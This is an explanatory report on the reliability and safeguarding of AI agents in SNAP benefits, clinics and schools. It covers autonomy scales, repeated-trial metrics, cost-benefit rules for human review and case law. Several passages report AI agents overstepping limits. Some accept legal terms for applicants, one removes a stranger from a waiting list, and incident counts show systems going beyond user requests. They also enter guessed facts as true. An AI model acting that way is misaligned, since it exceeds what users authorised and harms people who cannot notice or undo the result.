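# AI agents in social services, healthcare and education: errors, evidence and safeguards where people are vulnerable

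## What do AI agents do in benefits offices, clinics and schools?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, the software connections that let it open a case file, submit a form or place an order. Jonathan Chen, who teaches medicine at Stanford, distinguished agents from chatbots in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025): "Chatbots say things. AI agents can do things." Benefits offices, hospitals and schools have processed cases by computer for decades, and many added chatbots more recently. People tend to call all of these systems "AI".

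Formal definitions tend to be looser. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes one that covers anything automated that reacts to its surroundings and acts to pursue its goals, which would arguably include a thermostat. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) requires the system to contain at least one AI model. Both definitions centre on taking actions, which is the part that matters to someone whose food or medicine depends on the outcome.

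### One renewal, handled three ways

SNAP, formerly called food stamps, is the US food assistance programme, which states run under federal rules. It costs more than $100 billion a year, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026), and roughly 36 million people receive it. Households must periodically prove that they still qualify. In an invented example, a warehouse worker with two children, who is paid every two weeks, has a renewal due this month. She must report her rent, her income and who lives with her, and upload her pay stubs.

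An automated decision system is older software that decides or scores cases by fixed rules or a statistical model, without planning its own steps. A caseworker enters an applicant's figures, and the program applies the income limits and calculates the benefit. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) puts Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS in this group. When such systems failed, it was typically because someone had coded a rule wrongly. Catalonia runs a similar system for households behind on their energy bills. It gathers their data, checks it against set criteria and produces a pre-filled eligibility report. The same inputs always give the same result, which makes it easier for people to understand and challenge the outcome, according to the OECD's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence in Social Security*.

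When a worker asks a chatbot which pay stubs to send, it gives her an answer, but nothing in her file changes until she acts. The answer can still be bad. Rystrøm and colleagues use the example of New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Even then, a person had to act on the answer before it could have any effect.

An agent given the goal of completing the renewal opens the stubs, reads the amounts, looks up the state's wage records, messages the worker about a missing rent receipt, fills in the form and submits it. Suppose that early on it reads a two-week stub as one week's pay. The form then shows double her monthly income, every later step uses that figure, and her benefits stop because she appears to be over the limit. This is a wrongful denial, which means refusing, cutting or ending a service to which someone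 is entitled. No one miscoded a rule or mistyped a number. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that agents therefore need to be monitored while they run, because inspecting the final output comes too late.

Their own example of a public-sector agent is Estonia's Bürokratt, a hand-coded chatbot that the government is rebuilding around a language model so that it can query state databases. In June 2026 they still described such systems as in their infancy. Many of the tools benefits offices now buy do only one of the steps above. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes tools in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia that analyse SNAP cases and flag possible problems, but flagging alone does not make a tool an agent.

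### Whom the agent serves

Some agents and related tools check documents, review claims or sort cases for an agency or an insurer. Pennsylvania's Document AI, the subject of Civic Tech Chat's *Six Weeks to Launch*, is meant to catch bad uploads before they reach a caseworker. States have a strong financial reason to buy these tools. Under President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, most states that get at least 6 percent of SNAP payments wrong will eventually have to cover 5, 10 or 15 percent of benefit costs themselves. The national error rate in fiscal 2025 was 10.62 percent, Blake reports, counting underpayments as well as overpayments. Renewals will also become more frequent from 2027 in SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* describes states using AI for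 some of that extra work.

Other agents assist professionals. In clinics they mostly work inside the electronic health record (EHR), where staff keep charts and place orders. Oracle sells hospitals an agent that lets nurses search the record by voice, summarises a patient's stay and enters bedside observations, according to Pennic (2026), in *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*. Epic, a rival EHR vendor, extended its agents in October 2026 so that they can look up information and perform tasks in other companies' software, according to Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*. Schools keep courses, grades and messages in a learning management system (LMS), where an agent might draft feedback or a grade for a teacher. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) lists personalised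 instruction, assessment, learning companionship and help for teachers among the uses in education.

An agent can also help clients directly, by filling in an application or tracking down a missing document for them. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that one in three people who apply for SNAP are denied because they do not make it through the process, rather than because they are ineligible.

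Sometimes both sides of a transaction could have an agent. In prior authorization, for example, a clinic must get an insurer's approval before the insurer will pay for a treatment. An agent at the clinic can write the request while another at the insurer reviews it, and the patient may never see what the agents exchanged.

Who is held responsible for the misread pay stub depends on the arrangement. If the state's own agent makes the mistake, the doubled income becomes an official finding. The applicant, who sent the right papers, learns of the problem from a notice and has to work out what went wrong in a process she never saw. If the agent drafts for a caseworker who signs the draft, the household loses just as much food, but a named employee answers for the error. Researchers call this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact. If the applicant used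 an agent of her own, she has signed the false figure herself, and to the agency it looks like her misstatement. Axios notes that slightly inconsistent income figures on different aid applications can be enough to remove eligible people from a programme.

Wrongful approvals also shift the burden. Suppose a neighbour earns too much to qualify for a benefit, but her own agent enters only half her income on the form. The state then grants the benefit by mistake, and she could later have to repay the money.

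### From suggesting to acting alone

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design choice separate from capability, since even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step. They also separate it from what the agent's tools let it do. A program that runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy even if it can only call a calculator.

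Their scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In a SNAP renewal, the levels would look roughly like this.

At the lowest level, the caseworker does the renewal and the agent makes suggestions, such as pointing out that a pay stub covers two weeks. The tool described in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) appears to be near this level. It pulls insights from patient records for outpatient visits, and Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to use it. At the next two levels, the agent drafts the form. A caseworker acting as a collaborator can edit the draft directly or take over the job, while a consultant can only comment and have the agent redo it. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs sign-off. An observer can only read the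 log and press an emergency stop.

Feng and colleagues think the lowest level suits high-stakes expert work, and the approver level suits jobs with many small, low-stakes decisions. They warn that people who approve all day may stop reading what they approve. The approver level also depends on the agent correctly identifying which of its actions are consequential, meaning that they change a person's entitlement, treatment, record, grade or legal position. Even an address update can be consequential, because a mistake could send a termination notice to the old flat.

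The "user" on this scale is whoever issues the request. When a public agency uses an agent, the user is the agency, so "a human approves every action" can be true even though the claimant has no role on the scale.

Most agents are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium that compares several scales of agent autonomy. One exception is a pilot in Utah in which AI renews prescriptions.

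### Right once, or right every time

Tests of agents usually report pass@1, the share of tasks an agent completes on one attempt. Programmers also like pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because they can check the attempts automatically and keep one that works. A benefits office cannot send a family several wrong decisions before the right one. *τ-bench* (2024), a customer service test, introduced pass^k for this reason. It is the share of tasks an agent completes on all of k attempts. Testers estimate it by running each task n times, counting the c successes, and calculating the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure, which is C(c,k)/C(n,k). They then average over the tasks.

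An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of succeeding three times in a row. Likewise, an agent that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of completing 20 independent steps, and a less than 50% chance of completing 69. Ord (2025) gives an everyday example in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* A 50% chance of getting through Monday's work leaves a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

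In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores fall when tasks are repeated. They gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and staff IT requests, ran each task 20 times, and checked whether the right records had changed in the database. These tasks are related to benefits and clinic work, but not the same.

| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | All 20 attempts (pass^20) |
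|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, so a test that allowed retries would have made it look excellent.

The simple formula wrongly assumes that the model is equally likely to succeed at every task. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on each one, it would manage 20 successes in a row about three times in ten thousand. It did so on almost half the tasks, which is possible only if it nearly always completes some tasks and nearly always fails others. A household with an ordinary pay stub may therefore be safer than the average suggests, while one whose circumstances the agent handles badly could get the same wrong answer at every renewal.

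Steps within a task aren't independent either. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) built chains of up to 20 dependent software requests and compared the results with the formula's prediction. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of individual subtasks, which predicts that it would complete about 35% of full chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since a chain can pass without the agent repeating every intermediate check. Wan and colleagues think the rest arises because an agent that copes with the early part of a particular environment tends to cope with the later part too. The figure for any single model is unreliable because there were only eleven full-length environments, but across 19 models the gap was still 33 percentage points.

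Agents can also recover from errors. Among 727 runs containing errors in *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents finished the task 60.0% of the time when they recovered from every error and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Recovering from only some errors did not help (18.0%). But one error makes the next more likely. In the reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses, the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one.

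Ord now thinks the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on, rather than staying constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that this decline may be partly an illusion. Agents tend to fail early on hard tasks, so the runs that survive are disproportionately the easy ones, and the risk seems to fall even if it never changes within any single task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, uses independent compounding as a baseline and finds that runs are more likely to split into those that go fine and those that go badly wrong, and that there is no reliable way yet to predict which will happen.

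More is known about how runs fail. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to find where the error began in 95 failed runs. The typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The misread pay stub could easily go uncorrected in the same way, even though the agent had already opened the state records showing the correct monthly wage.

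## Why ask for stricter safeguards than for a general assistant?

The case for stricter safeguards in benefits, healthcare and schools has to rest on what a mistake does and who can put it right, rather than on how often agents make mistakes. A general assistant, meaning a consumer AI product for everyday tasks such as shopping or booking travel, may run on the same model as an agency's benefits agent and misread numbers just as often. But if it gets a shoe size wrong, the customer notices when the shoes arrive and sends them back.

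The task matters more than the product, so a shopping assistant that fills in a SNAP form needs the same safeguards as an agent built for the purpose. Propel, which makes an app for people on benefits, tested leading consumer agents on SNAP applications. The agents found the right forms and uploaded documents, but they also entered wrong information and accepted legal terms on the applicant's behalf. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* concludes that this work demands "a much higher bar of accuracy and reliability".

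### What happens after the mistake

The argument has five premises. The most obvious is that vulnerable people can lose more from an error. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, because an eligible person could lose "the very means by which to live" while the dispute was pending. Justice Lewis Powell quoted that passage in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, and treated the size of the possible loss as one of the factors a court must weigh.

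The loss is also harder to reverse. Disability claimants who won their appeals in the 1970s got all their missed payments back, but Powell accepted that anyone who went as far as a hearing would wait more than a year. Figures from 1965 that were before the Court put the median income of a disabled worker's family at $2,836 and its median liquid assets at $940, or about four months' income. Back pay arrives after people have already fallen behind on rent and skipped meals. In a clinic or a school, there may be no equivalent of back pay. A patient can't take last month's medicine now, and a corrected grade is of little use once the admissions deadline has passed.

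The person affected may also be unable to notice a mistake or contest it. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron described automated benefits systems that cut people off with no warning, or with notices that barely explained why. Some kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so the agency could not have explained the decision. The *Goldberg* Court had already observed that most welfare recipients could not write an effective appeal or pay someone to write it. Smaller errors may be even harder to notice, so a household that gets $210 a month when the rules entitle it to $290 may never find out.

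SNAP applicants also can't turn to a rival office the way a dissatisfied shopper can change shops. Citron contrasts public systems with a stock-picking algorithm, which its owner will adjust or drop once it loses money. Agencies face no comparable pressure to fix software that wrongly refuses people. They may also learn from only one kind of error. Officials will probably study what went wrong if the US no-fly list misses a terrorist, but probably not if it flags a four-year-old. An agency that investigates overpayments but never refusals would, over time, tune its agent to refuse more often.

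The last premise is that an agent can repeat the same error across many more people than a caseworker can. A caseworker who misreads fortnightly pay stubs harms people in her own caseload, while an agent used across a state can harm everyone there with that kind of stub. Judging by the repeated trials by Li and colleagues, the agent's errors would probably be concentrated in the same sorts of household rather than spread at random. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, add that one agent's failure can trigger failures in other agents that depend on it. This is a forecast from a workshop of thirty experts rather than a measured result.

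Only some of these reasons are specific to vulnerable people. How much someone loses, and whether they can repair the loss or contest it, depend heavily on their savings, health, education and free time. The other two reasons apply to everyone. Wealthy people can't switch tax authorities either, and a fault in an airline's booking system also affects thousands of customers. Monopoly and repetition make any public automation riskier, and they do the most damage when people can't easily absorb or contest a mistake.

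### When a check is worth its cost

None of these premises shows that a safeguard is worth having, since safeguards cost something too. Take the simplest one, a person who reviews the agent's action before it takes effect. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, H the harm if it goes through, and r the share of that harm that someone later repairs. Without review, the average lasting harm per case is p × H × (1 − r). If the reviewer catches a share q of the errors, review prevents that share of the harm. But it costs c in staff time and d in delay on every case, including all the cases the agent got right. Review is therefore worthwhile when

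p × q × H × (1 − r) > c + d.

The numbers below are invented. They give a shopping agent and a benefits agent the same error rate and equally good reviewers.

| | Shopping order | Food-benefit denial |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Share of errors caught (q) | 60% | 60% |
| Harm if it goes through (H) | $40 | $3,000 |
| Share later repaired (r) | 90% | 40% |
| **Harm prevented per review** | **$0.12** | **$54** |
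| Cost of review (c) | $0.50 | $15 |
| Cost of delay (d) | $0.10 | $5 |
| **Total cost per review** | **$0.60** | **$20** |

The $3,000 is three months of a $500 benefit, plus another $1,500 for the borrowing, late fees and missed meals that follow. Reviewing the denial prevents 450 times as much harm as reviewing the order, although the two agents are equally accurate. This is because the harm from a wrong denial is 75 times as large and six times as likely to go unrepaired.

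It can be more useful to reverse the calculation and ask how accurate an agent must be before review is no longer worthwhile. The shopping agent could be wrong on up to a quarter of its orders, while the benefits agent would have to be wrong on fewer than about 1.9% of its denials. "Stricter safeguards" can therefore mean that an error rate too low to justify review in one setting is well above the limit in the other.

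The rule has three weaknesses. It assumes that reviewers never turn a right decision into a wrong one. It also depends on q, which falls to zero if reviewers approve everything in front of them, and then review is never worthwhile, however great the harm. Finally, it adds up losses that fall on different people. The agency pays for the reviewer while the household bears the wrongful denial, so an agency that looks only at its own budget will review too little, and may even save money from wrongful denials.

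### The Supreme Court's version

American courts have weighed similar factors since 1976. George Eldridge received federal disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it thought he was no longer disabled. Eldridge replied in writing, disputing part of its account of his condition, and the government stopped his benefits. He sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing before they stopped, as welfare recipients did after *Goldberg*, but lost 6–2, according to FindLaw.

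Powell said a court should consider three factors, which correspond roughly to terms in the review rule. The first is the private interest at stake, H × (1 − r). The second is the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, together with the probable value of any extra safeguard (p and q). The third is the government's interest, including the expense and administrative burden (c). Citron notes that the judge and economist Richard Posner reads the test as an attempt to minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of the procedures that prevent them. The review rule does that for a single extra step.

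Eldridge lost largely on the first two factors. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and a family that lost them could fall back on other help, including food stamps. Because food stamps were part of that fallback, the same reasoning supports stricter safeguards for an agent that handles them. Powell also thought that a hearing would add little accuracy, because these decisions turned mostly on written medical reports and seldom on whether a witness was telling the truth. A hearing might add equally little when a decision depends on pay stubs, but hearings are expensive, and a caseworker who rechecks the stub for two minutes may catch the same misreading at almost no cost.

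He argued that because social welfare budgets are limited, money spent on reviews to protect people who turn out to be ineligible may in the end "come out of the pockets of the deserving". Supporters of stricter safeguards need to answer this argument.

Two features of the opinion fit agents badly. First, Powell wanted procedures designed around "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Suppose that an agent errs on 2% of ordinary renewals but on 62% of renewals from households with irregular income, which make up one in twenty. Its overall error rate is still 5%. With the other figures in the table, reviewing an ordinary denial prevents about $22 of harm, barely more than the $20 it costs, while reviewing a denial to a household with irregular income prevents about $670. A court or agency that looked only at the overall error rate would treat the two kinds of denial alike.

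The other problem is how to measure p. The parties in *Mathews* offered reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%. The high figure covered only people who had already lost a first reconsideration and appealed again. The low one divided the later reversals by all denials of benefits, and left out the mistakes that officials had corrected at reconsideration, typically within about two months. But a rate calculated over all denials in effect counts every unappealed decision as correct. If the people wronged most often are also the least able to appeal, the system will look most accurate for them. Powell said that bare statistics rarely settle whether a process is fair, and gave these little weight.

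### One fault, thousands of cases

Citron's main objection to *Mathews* is about how costs are counted. When a court orders a hearing for one person, everyone in that position later must usually get the same hearing, at the same cost. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court refused full evidentiary hearings to nine suspended school students. Schools could have afforded nine hearings, but they would have had to hold one for every future suspension.

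Software changes that, because having an expert work out why a program reached a decision is expensive, but once someone has fixed the fault, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. A court that looks at a single claimant therefore counts the whole cost of the investigation but only a small part of the benefit. Suppose it costs $200,000 to discover that an agent misreads one large employer's pay stubs. Preventing one wrongful denial is worth $1,800 on the numbers above, so a court considering one family would refuse to order the investigation. But the investigation pays for itself if it prevents at least 112 wrongful denials, and if the agent would otherwise have repeated the mistake on 500 families, it prevents $900,000 of harm.

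The argument also applies to AI agents, but their faults may be harder to fix permanently. Citron was writing about automated decision systems, in which a programmer can correct a faulty rule and be fairly sure it stays corrected. An agent built on a language model may have no single rule to correct. New instructions that stop it misreading one kind of stub could change how it reads another, and the next version of the model could bring back the old fault. Some of the cost that Citron treats as fixed would therefore recur, because the agent would need repeated testing. That cost would probably still be small compared with the harm from a fault that affects a whole state, but "almost for free" is too optimistic.

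Citron also doubted that hearings would catch these errors. People tend to assume that computers are right (automation bias), so a hearing officer may accept the software's result even when the claimant has good evidence against it. The law does little about this, since it generally disqualifies officers for personal connections to the parties but not for trusting a machine too much. She proposed that systems record the facts and rules behind each small decision, that agencies train hearing officers to expect faults, and that officers explain in writing how far they relied on the computer.

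Citron also argued that agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion, such as whether someone's extenuating circumstances excuse a missed deadline. One reason was that fixed rules can't anticipate every excuse. That reason is much weaker today, because a language model can read a letter about a hospital stay and respond sensibly. Her other reason was that programmers change policy whenever they translate it into code, without the public comment that an agency's own rules would require and without the power to make rules. An agent that decides which excuses are good enough is also making policy, and its skill at reading letters doesn't give it the authority to do so.

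### Vulnerable people or vulnerable situations?

Research ethics has traditionally decided who should get extra protection by listing groups, such as children, older people and people with disabilities. Luna (2019), in *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, instead describes vulnerability as layered. On this view, a person is vulnerable to particular things in particular circumstances, rather than simply vulnerable, and the layers can come and go.

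*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea for AI systems. It is about companion chatbots, which pose different dangers from benefits agents, but its objections to lists of vulnerable groups apply here too. It gives the example of a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and has just lost a spouse. A system with separate rules for old, ill and isolated people would have to apply the strictest rule or pick one arbitrarily. Lists also miss people. No standard list would include the warehouse worker with the misread pay stub, because she is a healthy adult with a job. But she has two children and no savings, so she is highly vulnerable to that particular mistake during the month of her renewal.

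The review rule accounts for vulnerability without labelling anyone, because whatever makes someone vulnerable increases the harm from an error (H) or reduces the share of it that is repaired (r). For a similar household with savings to live on and a relative who knew how to appeal, the same wrongful denial might cause $1,600 of harm, with 80% of it repaired. Review would then prevent $9.60 of harm and cost $20.

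In practice, it seems better for an agency to base the level of protection mainly on the action being taken than to estimate those figures for every family. Estimating them would require intimate information about people's savings and relatives, and the agency would get a lot of it wrong. Nearly everyone who depends on SNAP would struggle without it, so an agency can review every proposed termination without deciding who is vulnerable. Xu and colleagues would still let group membership raise the starting level of protection, as long as it isn't the only factor. Children are their clearest example, because the most important risks to a child may never appear in what the child says. This applies fairly directly to schools, where a ten-year-old is unlikely to challenge a grade or realise that it needs challenging.

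Lists also invite paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Once an institution has labelled someone as fragile, it can easily discount what she says she wants. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an older person who misses a dose of medicine. She may have forgotten it, be confused, have side effects, or have decided not to take it. An agent that alerts her family every time would help in some of these cases but override her decision in the last.

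The charge of paternalism is strong against some safeguards and very weak against others, depending on whose freedom they limit. If a state forbids disabled applicants to use an agent because they are vulnerable, it takes useful help away from people who may struggle to fill in the form without it. Requiring a caseworker to check the state's own agent before it cuts off someone's food benefits restricts only the agency's choices. Showing an applicant the legal terms before she accepts them gives her more control. Most safeguards proposed for agencies' own agents limit the agency.

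### When checking does the harm

A harder objection is that caution hurts people too. Xu and colleagues explain that some philosophers call vulnerability "pathogenic" when an attempt to protect people creates or worsens it. Benefits paperwork may be an example. Each form and document request is meant to keep decisions accurate, but it also adds a point at which an eligible person may drop out.

Medicaid shows how large this harm can get. States had to keep people enrolled during the pandemic, and in April 2023 they began removing them again, a process known as the unwinding. Propel says that 17 million people lost coverage for procedural reasons, such as a form that never came back. The figure holds up. Tolbert and Corallo (2024), in *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*, written for the health research organisation KFF, count more than 25 million removals,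 69% of them procedural, which comes to about 17 million. GAO's *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance*, a 2025 report by Congress's audit office, has later data and puts the total at 26.8 million, about 70% of them procedural, or nearly 19 million. (The number is easy to mix up with an older one. In February 2024 Fortune (2024) reported that removals for all reasons would probably exceed 17 million.)

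Some of these 17 million people had stopped qualifying and had no reason to send the form back, though nobody knows how many. Others never saw the form. ABC 17 News reports in *20 million people lost their Medicaid coverage in the last year* that it often went to an old address or was hard to understand. GAO reports that about 14% of the people who lost full coverage between April and December 2023 were back on the programme by March 2024, which suggests that many of them had been eligible all along. In a KFF survey, 23% of adults who said they had been removed were uninsured when asked. Fortune reports that even before the pandemic, between 1 million and 1.5 million people left Medicaid every month, many of them still eligible.

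Other people never reach the renewal stage. In France, around 34% of households entitled to the minimum income benefit don't receive it in a given quarter, according to the OECD. Its working paper *Using AI to manage minimum income benefits and unemployment assistance* calls incomplete take-up of such benefits "the rule rather than the exception". According to the paper, AI could help more people and reach them sooner, but it could also make eligibility decisions systematically biased.

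The process that a faulty agent would replace is often bad too. Suppose 20 in every 100 eligible households now lose a benefit over paperwork, and an imperfect agent would cut that to 5. Keeping the agent out until it is nearly perfect would then mean that 15 more households in every 100 lose the benefit in the meantime. These numbers are invented, but anyone who wants to delay agents on safety grounds should have to provide real ones.

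The size of the delay term d in the review rule depends on which way the decision goes. If the agent proposes to end a household's benefit and payments continue during the review, the household loses nothing by waiting. The government pays some ineligible people for a little longer, which Powell counted as a reason against hearings, but the sum is modest when $500 a month is at stake and the review takes a few days. Delay is therefore a weak objection to reviewing terminations.

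The case against reviewing approvals is much stronger. Suppose the agent proposes to grant a $500 monthly benefit, with the same 5% error rate and the same reviewers. A wrongful approval might leave the family with a debt that does $600 of harm, half of it later repaired. Review then prevents $9 of harm per case. It costs $15 in staff time, and if the queue is ten days long, the family goes without about $167 of food money while it waits. Even if the harm from that delay is only a fifth of that amount, review costs $48 in total. The agency should let the agent approve benefits and check a sample afterwards. Doubling the harm to $1,200 and assuming none of it is repaired raises the benefit of review only to $36. With no queue, though, that $36 would exceed the $15 of staff time, so whether to review approvals when mistakes are this harmful depends on how long people have to wait.

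The queue also depends on how much the agency chooses to review. Propel reports nearly 400 vacancies at Pennsylvania's human services department. An understaffed office that checks every approval will take longer to reach the denials, where checking is most useful.

Medicaid already works somewhat like this. A state must first try to renew people automatically from data it holds, such as income records from SNAP. If the data show that someone qualifies, the state must renew their coverage without asking them for anything. If they don't, it must contact the person before ending coverage, so missing data alone can't end it. Just over 60% of renewals during the unwinding were automatic. Of the six states that removed the smallest share of people, five made more than 65% of their renewals automatically. That is only suggestive, because states differed in other ways. Maine, which removed the fewest,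 had paused procedural removals for a year. These were automated decision systems, not AI agents, but they show that a programme can automate approvals on a large scale while setting a stricter standard for ending coverage.

Beyond benefits, this argument fits prior authorization fairly well but prescribing much less well. An insurer's agent does little harm if it sometimes approves a scan it should have refused, while a wrongful refusal can delay treatment. In prescribing, approving the wrong drug can injure the patient within days, and refusing to renew the right one can be just as dangerous, so neither decision is safe to leave unchecked by default.

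## Which errors do the most harm?

The review rule uses a single term, p, for the chance that an action is wrong, but an agent handling a SNAP renewal can make very different kinds of errors. It can cut off a family that qualifies, approve one that doesn't, or send a woman's new address to the man she moved to escape. The table sorts such errors by their effect on the person, using invented examples.

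| Error | Example | Will the person notice? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial | Benefits stop because the agent misread a pay stub | Usually within a month, but a benefit that is merely too low can go unnoticed for years | The money, yes; missed meals, medicine and care, no |
| Wrongful approval | The agent renews a benefit for a family over the income limit, or a drug that the patient should stop taking | Rarely, until the bill or the side effects arrive | An agency can waive a debt, but an injury may be permanent |
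| Guessed fact entered as true | The agent can't find the family's child-care costs and enters zero | Almost never, since the file looks complete | Easily at first; less so once other decisions depend on it |
| Commitment without consent | The agent signs a declaration that everything on the form is true | Only if someone shows her what the agent signed | Sometimes, but she may have to prove that she never agreed |
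| Action on the wrong record | The agent closes the case of another woman with the same name | The other woman will, when her benefits stop | Usually, if the log identifies both records |
| Disclosure of private facts | The agent sends a new address to a violent former partner | Often too late | No |
| Work left unfinished | The agent fills in the form but never submits it | Usually after the deadline | Only if the office accepts late forms |
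| Failure to escalate | The agent finds two addresses on file and picks one | No | That depends on the error that follows |

The rows overlap. The first two are outcomes, and most of the others are ways an agent can cause them. An agent that enters zero for child care makes the benefit too low, and one that closes the wrong woman's case wrongly denies her benefits. Failure to escalate, where the agent guesses instead of passing the case to a person, does no harm unless the guess is wrong. Separating causes from outcomes is still useful because people generally see only the outcome. For example, a family learns that its benefits have stopped, but not that an agent chose between two addresses.

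Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 real incidents from two public databases by how the interaction broke down. The incidents involved chatbots as well as more autonomous systems, and one incident could count in several categories. In 261, the system went beyond what its user had asked for. In 152, nobody noticed an error until it had affected a later step or another person, and in 42 the people affected couldn't undo or correct what had happened. The researchers warn that these counts reflect what was reported, not how often each failure occurs. The count of unnoticed errors is probably the most misleading, since errors that nobody ever notices don't get reported.

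Small errors that go unnoticed can cost as much as dramatic ones. A household that gets $210 a month instead of $290 loses $2,880 if nobody notices for three years. That is nearly the $3,000 of harm assumed earlier for an outright denial, and the household never receives a termination letter that might prompt it to appeal. Wrongful approvals are even less likely to be noticed, because few people query a payment that is slightly too high. A family overpaid by $80 a month for three years owes $2,880 that it has probably already spent on food.

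An error can be undone only if the action leaves intact what is needed to reverse it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a booking system. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. That person had no connection to the agent or its user. The same could happen to someone waiting for housing or home care, and by the time she complained, people further down the list might already have received it.

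Guessing a missing fact is probably the most dangerous error across a benefits programme, although disclosing an address may well be the worst error in the table for a single victim. A guess makes the file look complete, so neither the applicant nor a caseworker has reason to check it, and one guess can cause a denial this year and a debt the next.

### Two systems that are both 95% accurate

An overall accuracy figure shows almost none of this. Suppose two systems each decide 100,000 renewals, 80,000 of them from households that qualify, and each makes 5,000 mistakes.

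| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Wrongful denials | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful approvals | 500 | 4,000 |
| Share of eligible households denied | 5.6% | 1.3% |
| Share of ineligible households approved | 2.5% | 20% |
| Share of all denials that are wrong | 18.8% | 5.9% |

Almost one in five of System A's denial letters is wrong, compared with about one in seventeen of System B's. But System B approves a fifth of the households that don't qualify. That is also a serious fault, and someone responsible for the budget might reasonably prefer System A.

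System A does more lasting harm to households. On the earlier invented figures, a wrongful denial does $1,800 of lasting harm and a wrongful approval does $300, so the total is $8.25 million for System A and $3 million for System B. The ranking doesn't depend on those exact figures. System A makes 3,500 more wrongful denials than System B and 3,500 fewer wrongful approvals, so it is worse whenever the average wrongful denial does more lasting harm than the average wrongful approval.

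That is usually true of food benefits, but harsh penalties can reverse it. Suppose the agency treats every overpayment as fraud and never corrects itself, so that each wrongful approval leaves $3,000 of harm. System B does $13.8 million of harm in total, compared with $9.6 million for System A. So anyone choosing between the systems needs to know how the agency treats people it has overpaid.

System A would score better than System B on the official measure of SNAP accuracy, the payment error rate. States' share of benefit costs will depend on this rate, which doesn't count wrongly rejected applicants, according to a Brookings Institution analysis cited in Daily Press' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*. If every household received the same amount and there were no other mistakes, the rate would be about 0.7% for System A and about 4.8% for System B.

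Michigan's health department now has an AI tool, run on Google's Vertex AI, that reads SNAP cases before payment. The department's chief operating officer told state senators that it would aim the tool at the cases most likely to produce a payment error. The department says eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. But if staff use the tool only to find payment errors, they will miss the families who wrongly received no benefits.

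### When a guess becomes a debt

The best evidence of how these errors affect people comes from older automated decision systems. None of the five described below was an AI agent.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to find fraud in October 2013. Judge David Lawson described how it worked in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020), and called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS compared the wages employers had reported with what claimants had told the agency. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants who used online accounts had 10 days to reply, and the rest had 14.

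The software automatically issued a finding of intentional fraud against anyone who missed the deadline. It did the same to anyone who ticked certain answers, even if she also stated that she hadn't given false information on purpose. It couldn't determine what a claimant had intended. It then billed her for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. If she neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the agency took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

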